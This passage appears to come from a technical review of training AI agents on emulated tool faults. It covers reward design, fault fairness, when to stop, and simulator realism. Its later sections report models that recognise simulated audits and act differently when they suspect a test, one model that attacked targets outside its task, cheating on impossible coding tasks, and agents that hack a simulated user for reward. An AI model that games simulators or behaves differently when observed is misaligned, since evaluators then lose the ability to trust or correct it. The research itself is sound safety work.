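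Standard GRPO also weakens the case for aiming at a success rate of exactly one half. It divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor $p(1-p)$ in any group that contains both successes and failures. The success rate $p$ then affects only the chance of getting such a group. With eight attempts, that chance is 94% at a success rate of 0.3 or 0.7 and 99% at 0.5.

A strong update isn't necessarily useful, either. The random outage has a success rate of one half, but its updates would only reinforce lucky attempts. GenEnv has a similar problem because its simulator can also write the scoring rule. If half of the variations had a wrong answer key and the agent solved all the others, $\hat{p}$ would be 0.5 and the simulator would receive the full reward.

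### What GenEnv achieved

The table compares GenEnv's agent with the model it started from, in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | After GenEnv |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 14.2 | 54.5 |
| BFCL, function calls | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| API-Bank, function calls | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle, questions that need several steps of reasoning | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| Average | 33.0 | 53.6 |

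ALFWorld and BFCL account for almost three-quarters of the average gain. For both, Guo and colleagues split multi-turn tasks into single steps and scored each step separately. An agent can do well by choosing the right next call when given a correct history. This doesn't test whether the agent could recover from its own earlier mistake, which practice with faults is supposed to teach.

The untrained model is also a weak baseline, since any training on the same tasks would produce part of the gain. A better comparison is with a version of GenEnv whose simulator wrote new tasks every epoch but never learned from the agent's results. The full system beat it by 12.3%, though *GenEnv* doesn't specify whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. If it refers to the final BFCL validation score of 0.458, the agent trained with the untrained simulator would have scored about 0.41 (relative)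 or 0.34 (percentage points). Either difference would be a worthwhile gain from training the simulator.

GenEnv's lead over offline data is much smaller. An agent trained on tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model, wrote in advance scored 0.438. That set contained 1,777 tasks, about 3.3 times the original 544, so Guo and colleagues describe GenEnv as more data-efficient. But their count leaves out the tasks that GenEnv's own simulator wrote during training. The untrained version wrote four variations per prompt in each epoch. If the trained version did the same for all 544 prompts, it would have written more than 21,000 tasks in ten epochs. GenEnv's advantage would then be that its simulator is small and takes little compute to run, not that its agent needed fewer tasks.

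The simulator learned to hit its target. The agent's success rate on simulated tasks began at 13.8% and stayed between about 40% and 60% for most of training, while the answers the tasks required grew from 137 to 204 tokens. An emulator trained to write faults might be steerable in the same way, but its faults would have to fit into a conversation already under way, which GenEnv does not test.

### Unsolvable mazes

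The clearest evidence for the danger of minimising the agent's return comes from grid worlds, not tools. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in small mazes. The adversary selects mazes rather than writing text. It adds new or edited mazes to a collection and keeps those that score highest on its objective.

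Walls block the way to the cheese in about 18% of the mazes from the ordinary generator. When the adversary minimised the mouse's return, such mazes made up about 80% of its collection in most versions of the experiment. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Adversaries that maximised regret quickly dropped the blocked mazes, since even the best possible policy scores zero there.

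Regret also helped to find rare mazes that were worth practising. In one experiment the cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner, so an agent could do well by heading for the corner and ignoring the cheese. With random sampling, agents kept this habit until the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of mazes, but with regret-maximising adversaries 1% was enough to break it. Similarly, an agent in the refund shop might retry after every timeout because the payment has nearly always failed. An emulator that maximised regret would write more of the rare timeouts that follow a successful payment, as long as it already wrote them sometimes.

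These results depend on a good estimate of regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate the best possible score for each maze exactly. They also tried an estimate that uses the highest score achieved so far instead. In a harder game with keys and chests, high scores rarely came up by chance, so this estimate gave the adversary misleading feedback, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than random sampling. Tool tasks are more like this harder game, because a developer can rarely calculate the best possible success rate. An executable environment with a scripted solution partly solves this problem, as long as the script uses only what the agent can see.

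### An adversary made from a traffic model

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study of autonomous driving, comes closer to turning an emulator into an adversary because it starts with a model that already predicts how the world responds, in this case how other vehicles move. The study trained this model to make a planner, the program that steers the car, perform worse. Up to two vehicles in each scene could act as attackers, and feasibility and realism checks limited what they could do. The model continued to produce ordinary traffic for the other vehicles.

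This adversary minimises the planner's return, within limits that keep it from making every scene hopeless. Once the adversary is trained, its weights stay fixed, and the planner trains on regret by learning to outperform a frozen reference planner in the same attacked scenes. This comparison keeps scenes that are hard for any planner from dominating the training.

The planner's score rose from 77.45 to 80.05 on a set of hard scenes and from 34.89 to 40.70 on a benchmark of rare interactions. In ordinary traffic it stayed the same or improved slightly. A version without the terms that preserve normal driving scored about the same on hard scenes (80.20), but its score in ordinary traffic fell from 90.71 to 88.60. This supports keeping clean tasks in the training of a tool-using agent.

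Nie and colleagues also tried alternating updates to the adversary and the planner throughout training. This took 2.35 times as much computing time and lowered the score on hard scenes to 78.30. Two of three training runs finished without failing, compared with all three when the adversary stayed fixed. Three runs are too few to estimate the failure rate, but the result is a reason to freeze a fault emulator while the agent trains. GenEnv updated both models every epoch without a reported collapse, so alternation can work, at least when the simulator is trained to target a moderate success rate for the agent.

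When two vehicles attack at once, the system estimates how much each contributed by replaying the scene with one attacker back in its normal role and measuring how much better the planner does. A fault emulator that combines faults could use the same method. Suppose the refund agent succeeds 30% of the time with both a timeout and a wrong amount, 35% with the timeout removed and 80% with the wrong amount removed. Removing the wrong amount raises the success rate by 50 points and removing the timeout raises it by five, so the emulator should get most of its reward for the wrong amount.

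Forcing two vehicles to attack in every scene, or searching harder for damaging moves, disrupted the planner more but made the traffic less realistic. A language model that writes tool responses has far more freedom than a simulated vehicle, which cannot move through a wall. Strengthening an emulator's attacks could similarly lead it to produce responses that no real service would return.

### An experiment to compare instruction with training

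A brief search found no direct comparison of instructed and reward-trained tool emulators. Fission-GRPO's Error Simulator doesn't provide one because it learned from example messages, not from the agent's results. GenEnv's comparison of its trained and untrained simulators is the closest, but the untrained simulator received no information about the agent's weaknesses, which a good instruction could include.

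A fair experiment would give the same base model five ways of choosing faults for an executable version of the refund shop and several similar services.

| Emulator | How it chooses faults |
|---|---|
| Fixed mix | A program draws from a list in equal proportions |
| Instructed | One adversarial instruction for every task |
| Instructed with feedback | The same instruction, plus the agent's latest success rate for each fault |
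| Trained on a target rate | $R_{\text{target}}$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ |
| Trained on regret | $R_{\text{regret}}$ with a stronger agent as the reference |

Each emulator would write its fault in the same format, and code would apply it to the stored state. Faults from all five emulators would be checked for recoverability in the same way, so that none gains an advantage merely from avoiding impossible tasks. Identical copies of one agent would then train for the same number of updates. The experimenters should also count the computing time used to train the emulators and run the reference agent, since an emulator that is only instructed needs neither.

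The main test should use kinds of fault that none of the emulators generated during training. It should also include fault-free tasks to catch agents that have become too suspicious. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference near a 50% success rate, with the usual 80% chance of finding it, would take about 1,600 independent test tasks per agent. The experimenters should also repeat the training several times. In the driving study, the standard deviation between runs was 0.40 points with a fixed adversary and 1.65 with alternating updates, and tool-using agents may vary more.

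The most informative comparison is between the instructed emulator with feedback and the two trained ones. If they produce equally good agents, the benefit comes from knowing the agent's weaknesses, and a developer can get it by updating a prompt. If agents from the trained emulators handle unfamiliar faults better, counting the distinct faults each emulator wrote per thousand tasks would help explain why, and would show whether instructed emulators repeat themselves as much as expected.

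## Keeping generated faults recoverable and fair

The comparison of emulators proposed above needs a check that discards impossible and unfair tasks. Finding a solution shows that a task is possible, but the agent may still have no way to tell which of two actions is right, or the grader may require a result that the fault has ruled out. Training on such unfair tasks rewards lucky guesses and can punish sensible behaviour.

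### Four tests of fairness

A fair fault passes four tests. Each example below is a fault in the refund shop that fails one of them.

1. **A successful course of action exists within the step and retry limits.** `issue_refund` times out three times, and the harness allows only two retries. No agent can pay the customer.
2. **The agent can learn what it needs from the responses available.** The refund times out while `get_balance` and `get_payment` are both down, and the money has moved in half of such cases. The agent can only guess whether to repeat the refund.
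3. **The fault follows a rule fixed before the agent acts.** `get_order` returns 38.00 instead of 48.00. When the agent checks `get_payment`, the emulator improvises and returns 38.00 there too. An emulator free to do this can defeat any check.
4. **The grader judges the faulted task, not the original one.** The payment service is down for the whole episode, and the agent accurately tells the customer that the refund has not gone through. The grader still looks for a balance of 60.00 and gives 0.

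The difference between the first two tests is easy to miss. Let $u$ stand for the facts hidden from the agent, such as whether the refund went through, and let $G$ be 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. With a limit of $H$ calls,

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{a_1,\dots,a_H} G(u, a_1,\dots,a_H)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[G(u,\pi)\big],$$

where the policy $\pi$ chooses each call from the history alone. The left side is the success rate of someone who knows the hidden facts, and the right side is the best rate any agent could reach. In the example with both checks down, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. A fair fault needs a right side close to 1.

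A fault can respond to the agent's behaviour and still pass the third test if its rule was there from the start. For example, a service might reject every call after the 60th in a minute.

The limits also need to allow careful behaviour. Suppose the refund call times out twice before any money moves. An agent that checks the payment record after each timeout needs six calls to finish: one for the order, three for the refund and two for the checks. With a limit of five calls, only an agent that skips a check can succeed, so training would reward it for risking a double payment.

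### Fault plans with a seed

The simplest way to set the rule in advance is to store it with the task. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) does this for 6,800 simulated tasks involving database records, document retrieval, files and scheduling. Each task has its own fault plan and limits on steps, tool calls and retries. A fault can start on a particular tool, on the nth call, on certain arguments, or at random with a fixed seed. Running the same agent again therefore produces the same faults.

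For training, the harness should compute each random draw from the seed, the tool's name and the number of earlier calls to that tool. If it took all draws from a single sequence instead, one extra balance check could move a timeout from the refund to another call.

One kind of fault in ToolMisuseBench makes error messages ambiguous, which can easily violate the second test. Suppose `issue_refund` now requires a field called `value` instead of `amount`. An error naming the missing field lets the agent correct its call. If the plan replaces that error with "request failed" and the documentation is out of date, the agent has to guess the name before its retries run out.

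Sigdel and Baral tested three rule-based agents on 1,000 tasks, and each completed 25%. The agents completed about half of the tasks that had timeouts or changed interfaces, and none of those that had rate limits or authorization failures. Raising the limit on tool calls from 4 to 32 made no difference. Sigdel and Baral conclude that simple repair strategies are too weak for these faults. The agents may also have failed because some tasks are impossible. The generator checks only that each task is coherent and that its faults refer to available tools, and there is no successful run to show that the tasks with rate limits or authorization failures can be completed.

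The timeout results also suggest the opposite problem. The simplest agent completed 49.9% of the timeout tasks without recovering from any timeouts, so in those tasks the fault either never occurred or didn't matter.

### Running a reference solution under the fault

A scripted solution can show whether the correct answer is still reachable after a fault is introduced. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Beyond Function Calling* to build ToolBench-X, a benchmark in which every fault must leave a way to the correct answer. Its tools are program code, and the faults include outdated documentation, arguments lost on the way to the tool, failed executions, oddly formatted results and conflicting sources.

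For each candidate task, a program ran one solution without the fault and another with it, and checked whether both reached the same answer. Of 1,250 candidates that already worked without a fault, 1,142 passed, so about one in twelve failed even though the generator was supposed to keep every task solvable. Another program searched the prompts, tool descriptions, error messages and hints for the answer, and 1,196 candidates passed. Five reviewers spent 800 hours on the tasks. They repaired or regenerated some of the failed candidates, removed 144 and kept 1,106.

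A successful reference run proves that at least one route works under that plan and within those limits. A failed run doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because another route may work. For example, the script for the clean refund calls `issue_refund` once, so it fails after any timeout, although an agent could check whether the refund went through and repeat the call if it didn't. To show that a task is impossible, the developer needs an argument that covers every route. A refund is impossible, for instance, if only `issue_refund` can add money to the customer's account and the plan blocks every call to it.

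In a small executable environment, the developer can also try every short sequence of calls. With five tools and one sensible set of arguments for each, there are 15,625 possible sequences of six calls, which a program can run on copies of the store. With ten sets of arguments per tool, there are more than 15 billion, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

Failures by a language model are even weaker evidence that a fault is unrecoverable. If a strong model fails all 16 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. In one condition, the server rejected the first three write attempts, and GPT-4o mini failed all 96 runs in one experiment. In another experiment, with different resource settings, GPT-6.1 Sol completed at least 17 runs during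 bursts of server errors.

A script that recovers from a fault doesn't show that the fault is fair, because the script's author knew what the fault was. The developer can check fairness by grouping fault plans that look identical to the agent at first and running the same script on all of them. For example, a request to issue a refund can time out before or after the refund is paid, and only a script that checks whether it was paid before trying again succeeds in both cases.

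In ToolBench-X, the best of twelve models completed 51.3% of the tasks. On a sample of 200 tasks, accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points when agents that had failed were given a short description of the fault, and by 3.5 to 11.5 points when they were given ten extra rounds instead. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly because they don't diagnose the fault. But success with a description shows only that the task could still be completed. In some tasks, the ordinary tool responses may not have contained enough evidence for agents to work out how, and the published review criteria don't explicitly cover this.

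### Faults that are harmless alone and fatal together

Two faults that are recoverable separately can make a task unrecoverable when they occur together. If `get_order` returns the wrong amount, the agent can recover because `get_payment` still returns the right one. It can also manage without `get_payment` when `get_order` is correct. But if `get_order` is wrong while `get_payment` is down, the agent has only a wrong record and the customer's claim, with no way to decide between them. Testing each fault separately would miss this, and testing combinations requires many more tests, since 20 faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

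The harness can avoid most of that work by listing, for each piece of information the agent needs, the calls that can provide it. The amount paid can come from `get_order` or `get_payment`, and confirmation of the refund from `get_balance` or `get_payment`. Before adding a fault, the harness removes from each list the calls that could no longer provide the information with the fault in place. If any list becomes empty, it rejects the fault or labels the episode unsolvable. It then runs the reference solution only on the combinations of faults it will use.

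In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a training environment around such a record, mostly for customer service in a shop. Each training episode belongs to one of three scenarios.

- **Retry.** The original route stays open.
- **Switch.** The harness blocks one tool for the whole episode, and the agent has to use an equivalent one. For instance, it can look up a product by name instead of by number.
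- **Stop.** The harness blocks every route, and the agent should pass the case on.

Each call to an unblocked tool also has a 40% chance of a random fault, with at most five random faults per episode and at most two in a row on the same tool. These limits keep a run of random faults from making a retry episode unsolvable. A call that returns an explicit fault is never executed, so the agent can always safely repeat a write after one.

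The reward conflicts with these rules in one case, when an agent meets two explicit errors in a row. The agent then has to make the same call three times, which the published settings treat as repetition and penalize by halving the reward. At the stated fault rates, this would happen to about 7% of calls until the episode reaches its limit on faults. In these cases the grader is judging the original task, in which an agent would not need to call a tool three times.

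The training groups also mix attempts of unequal difficulty. Each group has 16 attempts at a task, eight without faults and eight with them, and Chen and colleagues score all 16 against each other. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, all eight clean attempts succeed, and two of the eight faulted ones do. A recovery then gets an advantage of 0.77, the same as an easier clean success. Scoring the faulted attempts as their own group would raise a recovery's advantage to 1.73.

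Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way and tested it on 402 new tasks from the same domain. During training, the prompt also contained a guide with recovery statistics, alternative tools and rules for when to retry or stop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with the benchmark's original tools.

| Agent | No faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 |
| Untrained, with the guide | 65.3 | 36.9 |
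| Trained, without the guide | 64.5 | 26.4 |
| Trained, with the guide | 63.9 | 40.8 |

Training added 6.3 points without the guide and 3.9 with it, and performance on clean tasks stayed about the same. These results are encouraging, but they come from one training run. Chen and colleagues also did not train an otherwise identical agent on purely random faults, so the benefit of controlling which route is open is still unknown. The test left out the stop scenario because the benchmark's grader gives no credit for stopping.

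### Faults that no agent can fix

Training should include some unsolvable episodes because some real faults are unrecoverable. If the agent could recover from every fault in training, it would learn that another attempt is always worthwhile. When a real payment service closed an account, the agent might then keep calling the service or tell the customer that the refund had gone through. Each unsolvable episode should have a label and reward the agent for reporting the failure accurately.

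*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) trains agents on examples of recovery. It inserts failures into existing conversations to create more than 50,000 training transcripts, using GPT-5 to rewrite each conversation from the point of failure to include a suitable recovery. It also has a list of at least 55 failures, each paired with an action, which is sometimes to stop. After a "403 Forbidden" error, the agent should report the missing permission without retrying. After a server error, it should wait and retry, then report the failure if three or four attempts don't work. When the trained agent meets an error, it looks up the most similar failure on the list.

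The main measure is the recovery rate, the percentage of failures from which the agent recovered.

| Model | Untrained | Trained, without the list | Trained, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

Training alone added 27 to 38 points, and the list added another 15 to 31. However, GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that gave the expected recovery for each failure. The scores therefore partly measure how well the agent follows Vuddanti and colleagues' advice. No code determined whether a retry would have worked, and a grader following those guidelines would presumably count a prescribed stop as a recovery. The project page for *PALADIN* (2026) lists a task success rate of 91%, but the highest rate in the paper's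 main table is 83.5%.

Gupta found that an instruction to stop can make an agent give up too early. He compared two messages sent to agents that tried to finish before completing the task. One was neutral and offered another turn. The other listed the unfinished steps and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." In 216 matched pairs of runs with GPT-4o mini, there were 20 pairs in which only the agent with the neutral message succeeded, and 2 in which only the agent with the list of steps did.

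All 20 losses involved rate limits that lasted one or five seconds. The agents called none of the six tools still available and reported that a rate limit had stopped them. These reports were accurate, but the agents could have finished the task. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the advice produced no wins and 17 losses. Gupta cautions that another part of the message could be responsible. A revised message with more information about what had already run did help GPT-4o mini. These experiments changed only the prompt, but training agents with a reward for stopping could easily create the same habit.

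Chen and colleagues deliberately gave no such reward for this reason. They report that the agent still passed the case on more often, in 33.3% of episodes after unsolvable ones were added, up from 23.7% before. Unsolvable episodes never made up more than 25% of the mix, so if the 33.3% covers all episodes, the agent could have completed at least a quarter of the cases it passed on.

### How much to pay for stopping

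Suppose completing a task pays 1, and an accurate report of failure pays $r$, but only in episodes labelled unsolvable. Let $q$ be the share of such episodes, $\rho$ the agent's success rate when it tries to recover in a solvable one, and $\sigma$ the chance that it still reports accurately after trying in vain. An agent that stops at the first error and reports it earns $qr$ on average. One that tries first earns $(1-q)\rho + q\sigma r$. Trying therefore pays when

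$$(1-q)\,\rho > q\,(1-\sigma)\,r.$$

Early in training, $\rho$ might be 0.2, close to the untrained agent's success rate with faults in Bench2Robust. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 because the agent often runs out of steps or wrongly claims success.

| Unsolvable episodes, $q$ | Reward for a report, $r$ | Stop at once | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | **0.23** |
| 25% | 1 | 0.25 | **0.28** |
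| 50% | 1 | **0.50** | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.15 | **0.18** |

With a full reward for reports, the agent does better by giving up immediately once more than 29% of episodes are unsolvable. With a reward of 0.3, the threshold is 57%. Labeling which episodes are solvable matters more than either setting. Even with only 25% of episodes unsolvable, if the grader gave 0.3 for any honest report, including in solvable episodes, giving up immediately would earn 0.30 and trying first would earn 0.28.

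Lowering $r$ has less effect under GRPO than you would expect from the table, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels $r$ in any group of attempts at the same unsolvable task. The developer can leave out that division, as with the small penalty for checks, or control the share of unsolvable episodes instead.

Starting with no unsolvable episodes is also safer, since the agent can tolerate more of them as $\rho$ rises. Chen and colleagues made none of the episodes unsolvable in the first three phases of training, 10% in the fourth and 25% in the last. The agent could leave the fourth phase only if it passed more than half of the unsolvable cases without getting worse at the solvable ones.

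A stricter rule would remove the advantage of giving up immediately by rewarding a report only if the agent tried the reasonable paths or received a response that ruled them out. The harness can enforce this because it already has a record of the paths. After a timeout, the agent would have to check the payment and retry at least once. After a clear refusal of permission, it could stop unless it could work around the refusal with another tool. The list of required steps should be short. In Gupta's main experiment, 318 of 1,879 runs produced the correct files but failed the full requirements, usually because the agent had skipped required reading.

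The grader should compare the agent's report with the stored state. For the refund, the report only needs fixed fields for whether the money moved, how much the shop still owes, and which step failed. A false claim of success should score lower than an unnecessary stop, because otherwise a stuck agent would lose nothing by lying.

Even a well-designed reward can teach the agent to stop too soon in production, where permanent outages are rarer than in training. Suppose a temporary outage clears with probability 0.8 at each retry. After $n$ failed retries, the probability that the outage is permanent is

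$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,0.2^{\,n}}.$$

If 25% of outages in training are permanent, an outage that persists through two retries has an 89% chance of being permanent, and another retry has a 9% chance of working. If 1% are permanent in production, those chances are 20% and 64%. As with other faults, the developer should therefore weight unsolvable episodes towards their production rate, and separately measure how often the agent gives up on outages that would have cleared.

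## What the emulator's own habits teach the agent

Even a fair, recoverable fault can teach the agent the wrong thing. Training reinforces whatever helps the agent earn reward, which can include relying on how the emulator words its faults. The wording is then a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts reward in training but isn't part of the skill the agent is meant to learn.

### A shortcut in the refund shop

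Suppose an emulator returns order records with a wrong amount in 30% of training tasks. It adds a helpful sentence, such as "Amount taken from the latest available record," to 90% of the wrong records and 5% of the correct ones. The rest of the correct records are plain JSON.

The developer wants the agent to compare the record with the amount the customer mentions and to call `get_payment` when they differ. If customers mention an amount in 60% of tasks, this comparison catches 60% of wrong records. An agent can do better in training by checking whenever it sees the extra sentence, but the real order service never produces that sentence. The table shows the percentage of wrong records that each policy catches, assuming the sentence and the customer's figure are independent.

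| The agent checks the payment when | Emulated tools | Real tools |
|---|---|---|
| The record has the extra sentence | 90 | 0 |
| The customer's figure differs | 60 | 60 |
| Either is true | 96 | 60 |

In 1,000 training tasks, 300 have a wrong record. An agent that relies on the sentence completes 970 tasks and one that compares amounts completes 880, so training favours the shortcut. The shortcut also gives the agent less practice at comparing amounts. Once the agent reacts to the sentence, it misses only 30 wrong records, and comparing amounts would help in just the 18 of those tasks where the customer mentions an amount. Without the sentence, it would help in 180 tasks.

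New tasks from the same emulator would not reveal the problem, because the agent with the shortcut would again score higher. With real tools, that agent could also fail in the opposite way, by checking every refund if the service added a similar sentence to every record.

Explicit faults can create the same problem if emulated timeouts come with advice that real ones lack.

### Habits that could become shortcuts

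There is good evidence that language models have habits of this kind, but no study in this part tested what those habits teach an agent, so the consequences described here are inferences.

While building AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues found that stronger aligned models, meaning those trained more thoroughly to be helpful and avoid harm, tended to silently correct typos they were told to insert in user requests, or refuse to insert them. So they used the older GPT-4o-mini for typos and GPT-5-mini for paraphrases and other disturbances. An emulator might similarly repair JSON that it was told to break, which is another reason for the harness to check that each planned fault is present. An older model may follow such instructions more readily, but it may also make more unrequested mistakes.

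Emulators also tend to add explanations to their output. In *PhGPO*, Li, Cai and colleagues strip explanatory prefixes and markdown formatting from the emulator's output, which suggests that the model did not reliably write bare tool responses. If an emulator explains faulty responses more often than clean ones, the agent can use the explanation as a cue that a response is faulty, like the extra sentence in the refund shop. *PhGPO* uses simulated tools for both training and evaluation, so its scores would not reveal such a shortcut.

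Developers sometimes write an emulator's habits into its prompt. *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025), which describes a dataset of tool-use conversations, includes an emulator prompt in which the simulated computer can "operate without errors". The emulator should return an error only when the agent's call is invalid, and the error must clearly indicate the cause. An agent trained on such responses could learn to assume that every error is its own fault and comes with a clear explanation.

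*Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), a benchmark of related tasks, prompts its emulator to return three to five items whenever a request doesn't limit the length of the list. An agent trained with this prompt would rarely see a list that continues on a second page. If the real `list_orders` returned 10 of 14 orders, the agent would have little practice asking for the rest.

An emulator's habits are harder to correct when it also assigns the reward. In *Democratizing Tool Learning*, a single eight-billion-parameter model writes both the tool's result and a reward of −1, 0 or 1 in the same output. If it mistakenly confirms a call that achieved nothing, it may then reward the agent for making that call.

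### The easy mode of simulated users

The most thorough comparison of simulation with reality covers simulated customers rather than simulated tools. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from TAU-Bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

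The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when the customers were people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues call an "easy mode". Simulated customers gave more complete information early on and complained less when the agent made mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.

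The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users than it did with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions. A lower success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a simulated user is realistic, and the same caution applies to an emulator whose faults make an agent fail more often.

The easy mode may carry over to tools because the same kinds of models write both the customer's messages and the tool's responses, as o4-mini did in Simia. A model that volunteers every detail as a customer may also return unusually complete records and helpful errors as a tool. But a tool's schema leaves less room for such habits, data such as a bank balance has no direct counterpart to politeness or frustration, and code can compute what the response should contain.

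The study also tested an already trained agent and didn't train any, so it shows that simulated customers inflate scores but doesn't show that an agent learns a bad habit from them.

*LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating agent training tasks, comes closer to showing that. It trained agents with a language model playing the customer at two temperatures. At 0.1, which made the simulated customer highly predictable, the agent's training reward kept rising but its performance on τ²-Bench fell. At 1.0, performance did not fall. *LOGIGEN* calls this "user-simulator hacking" and suggests that the agent had learned to phrase questions in ways that drew out hints or favourable replies.

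That is plausible, but the agent trained at the lower temperature also saw less varied conversations, which could have hurt its performance even if it exploited nothing. A tool emulator at low temperature could create the same risk. If it always answers a vague query with the one record the agent needs, the agent could learn to send vague queries. None of the studies described here trained agents on emulated tool responses that differed only in style and then measured the effect on real tools.

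### Models that notice simulated tools

An agent might also recognise a simulation from many small signs together and behave differently as a result. The evidence comes mainly from automated audits, which test finished models for misconduct and do not train them. In these audits, one language model, the auditor, sets up a scenario and writes the tool responses while another model attempts a task.

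*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning of eight recent models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios at the UK AI Security Institute. In 89% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in less than 10%. In a majority of attempts, most models at least considered whether online services such as GitHub were simulated, but all except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real.

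Some of the clues were actual mistakes by the auditor. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated CAPTCHA with a bug in its code, which GPT-6 Astra correctly identified. The model also raised false alarms. It claimed that a file's hash, a string computed from the file's contents, was synthetic because it had 63 characters, but it had the correct 64.

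Language models are bad at computing hashes, so Souly and colleagues gave the auditor a program to do it. They also prompted the auditor to detect when the tested model had found an inaccuracy, then go back and rewrite the response. An emulator used for training needs the same kind of help with checksums, reference numbers and other values that a program can compute.

It is much less clear how noticing a simulation affects a model's behavior. GPT-6 Astra sometimes cited the simulation as a reason for attacking targets outside its task, but Souly and colleagues point out that this may have been a justification rather than the cause. A model could become more reckless if it believes the targets are fake, or more careful if it believes someone is testing its conduct.

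*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, found signs of the second effect. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, 24% of its attempts were unsafe, compared with 39% otherwise. But in one case, a model's reasoning stated that the scene was simulated and that refusing was probably correct, and the model still carried out the hazardous instruction. Models rarely mentioned the simulation, even though the images were visibly artificial.

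An agent trained on emulated faults may learn to be careful only with tools that look emulated. It could check every suspicious payment in training and none in production, because the training reward doesn't measure how it behaves with tools it takes to be real. The audits show that some current models can pick up the cues needed to tell the two apart, but not that agents learn to behave this way.

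### How well judges can tell simulation from reality

A model may notice that it is in a simulation without saying so. Researchers therefore show a judge model one real transcript and one simulated transcript and ask which is real. The realism win rate is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated transcript as real, so a rate of 50% means the judge does no better than guessing.

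Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, raised this rate by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the tested model criticise several drafts of each auditor action and choose the most realistic. In separate coding tests, they placed the model in a real coding harness.

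In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues simulated the tools that OpenAI employees used in Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services.

| Study | Help for the simulator | Win rate before (%) | Win rate after (%) |
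|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Real prompts, tool definitions and code | 4.6 | 32.8 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | Criticism and selection of drafts | 10 | 26 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Criticism and selection of drafts | 1 | 6 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | Real coding harness | 9 | 21 |
| Williams and colleagues | Context, code, logged responses and services | 11.6 | 49.5 |

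The last result suggests that real material helps more than better writing, but it is the most favourable case, since the simulator could run much of the code and look up what had happened in the original conversation. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so the two may have shared blind spots. In all three studies, the judge read the tested model's actions as well as the tool responses, so the rates don't measure the style of the responses alone.

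Greater realism did not change behaviour consistently. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used criticism to improve the audits, concerning behaviour increased in three models and decreased in GPT-5.5. But the scenarios had also become subtler, so realism may not explain these changes.

The judges also have biases. According to *Measuring eval awareness*, Sonnet 4.5 was 30 to 43 percentage points more likely to call a simulated transcript realistic when that transcript came second in the pair. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this bias from favouring one kind of transcript. Judges also mistake unusual events for signs of simulation. Sonnet 4.5 tended to rate real conversations about harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary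 coding sessions.

Faults are unusual events too, so the real examples need to include real faults. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does the same with misbehaviour, which occurs in ten of its 30 real sessions so that a judge can't treat it as a sign of simulation.

### Four tests for a developer

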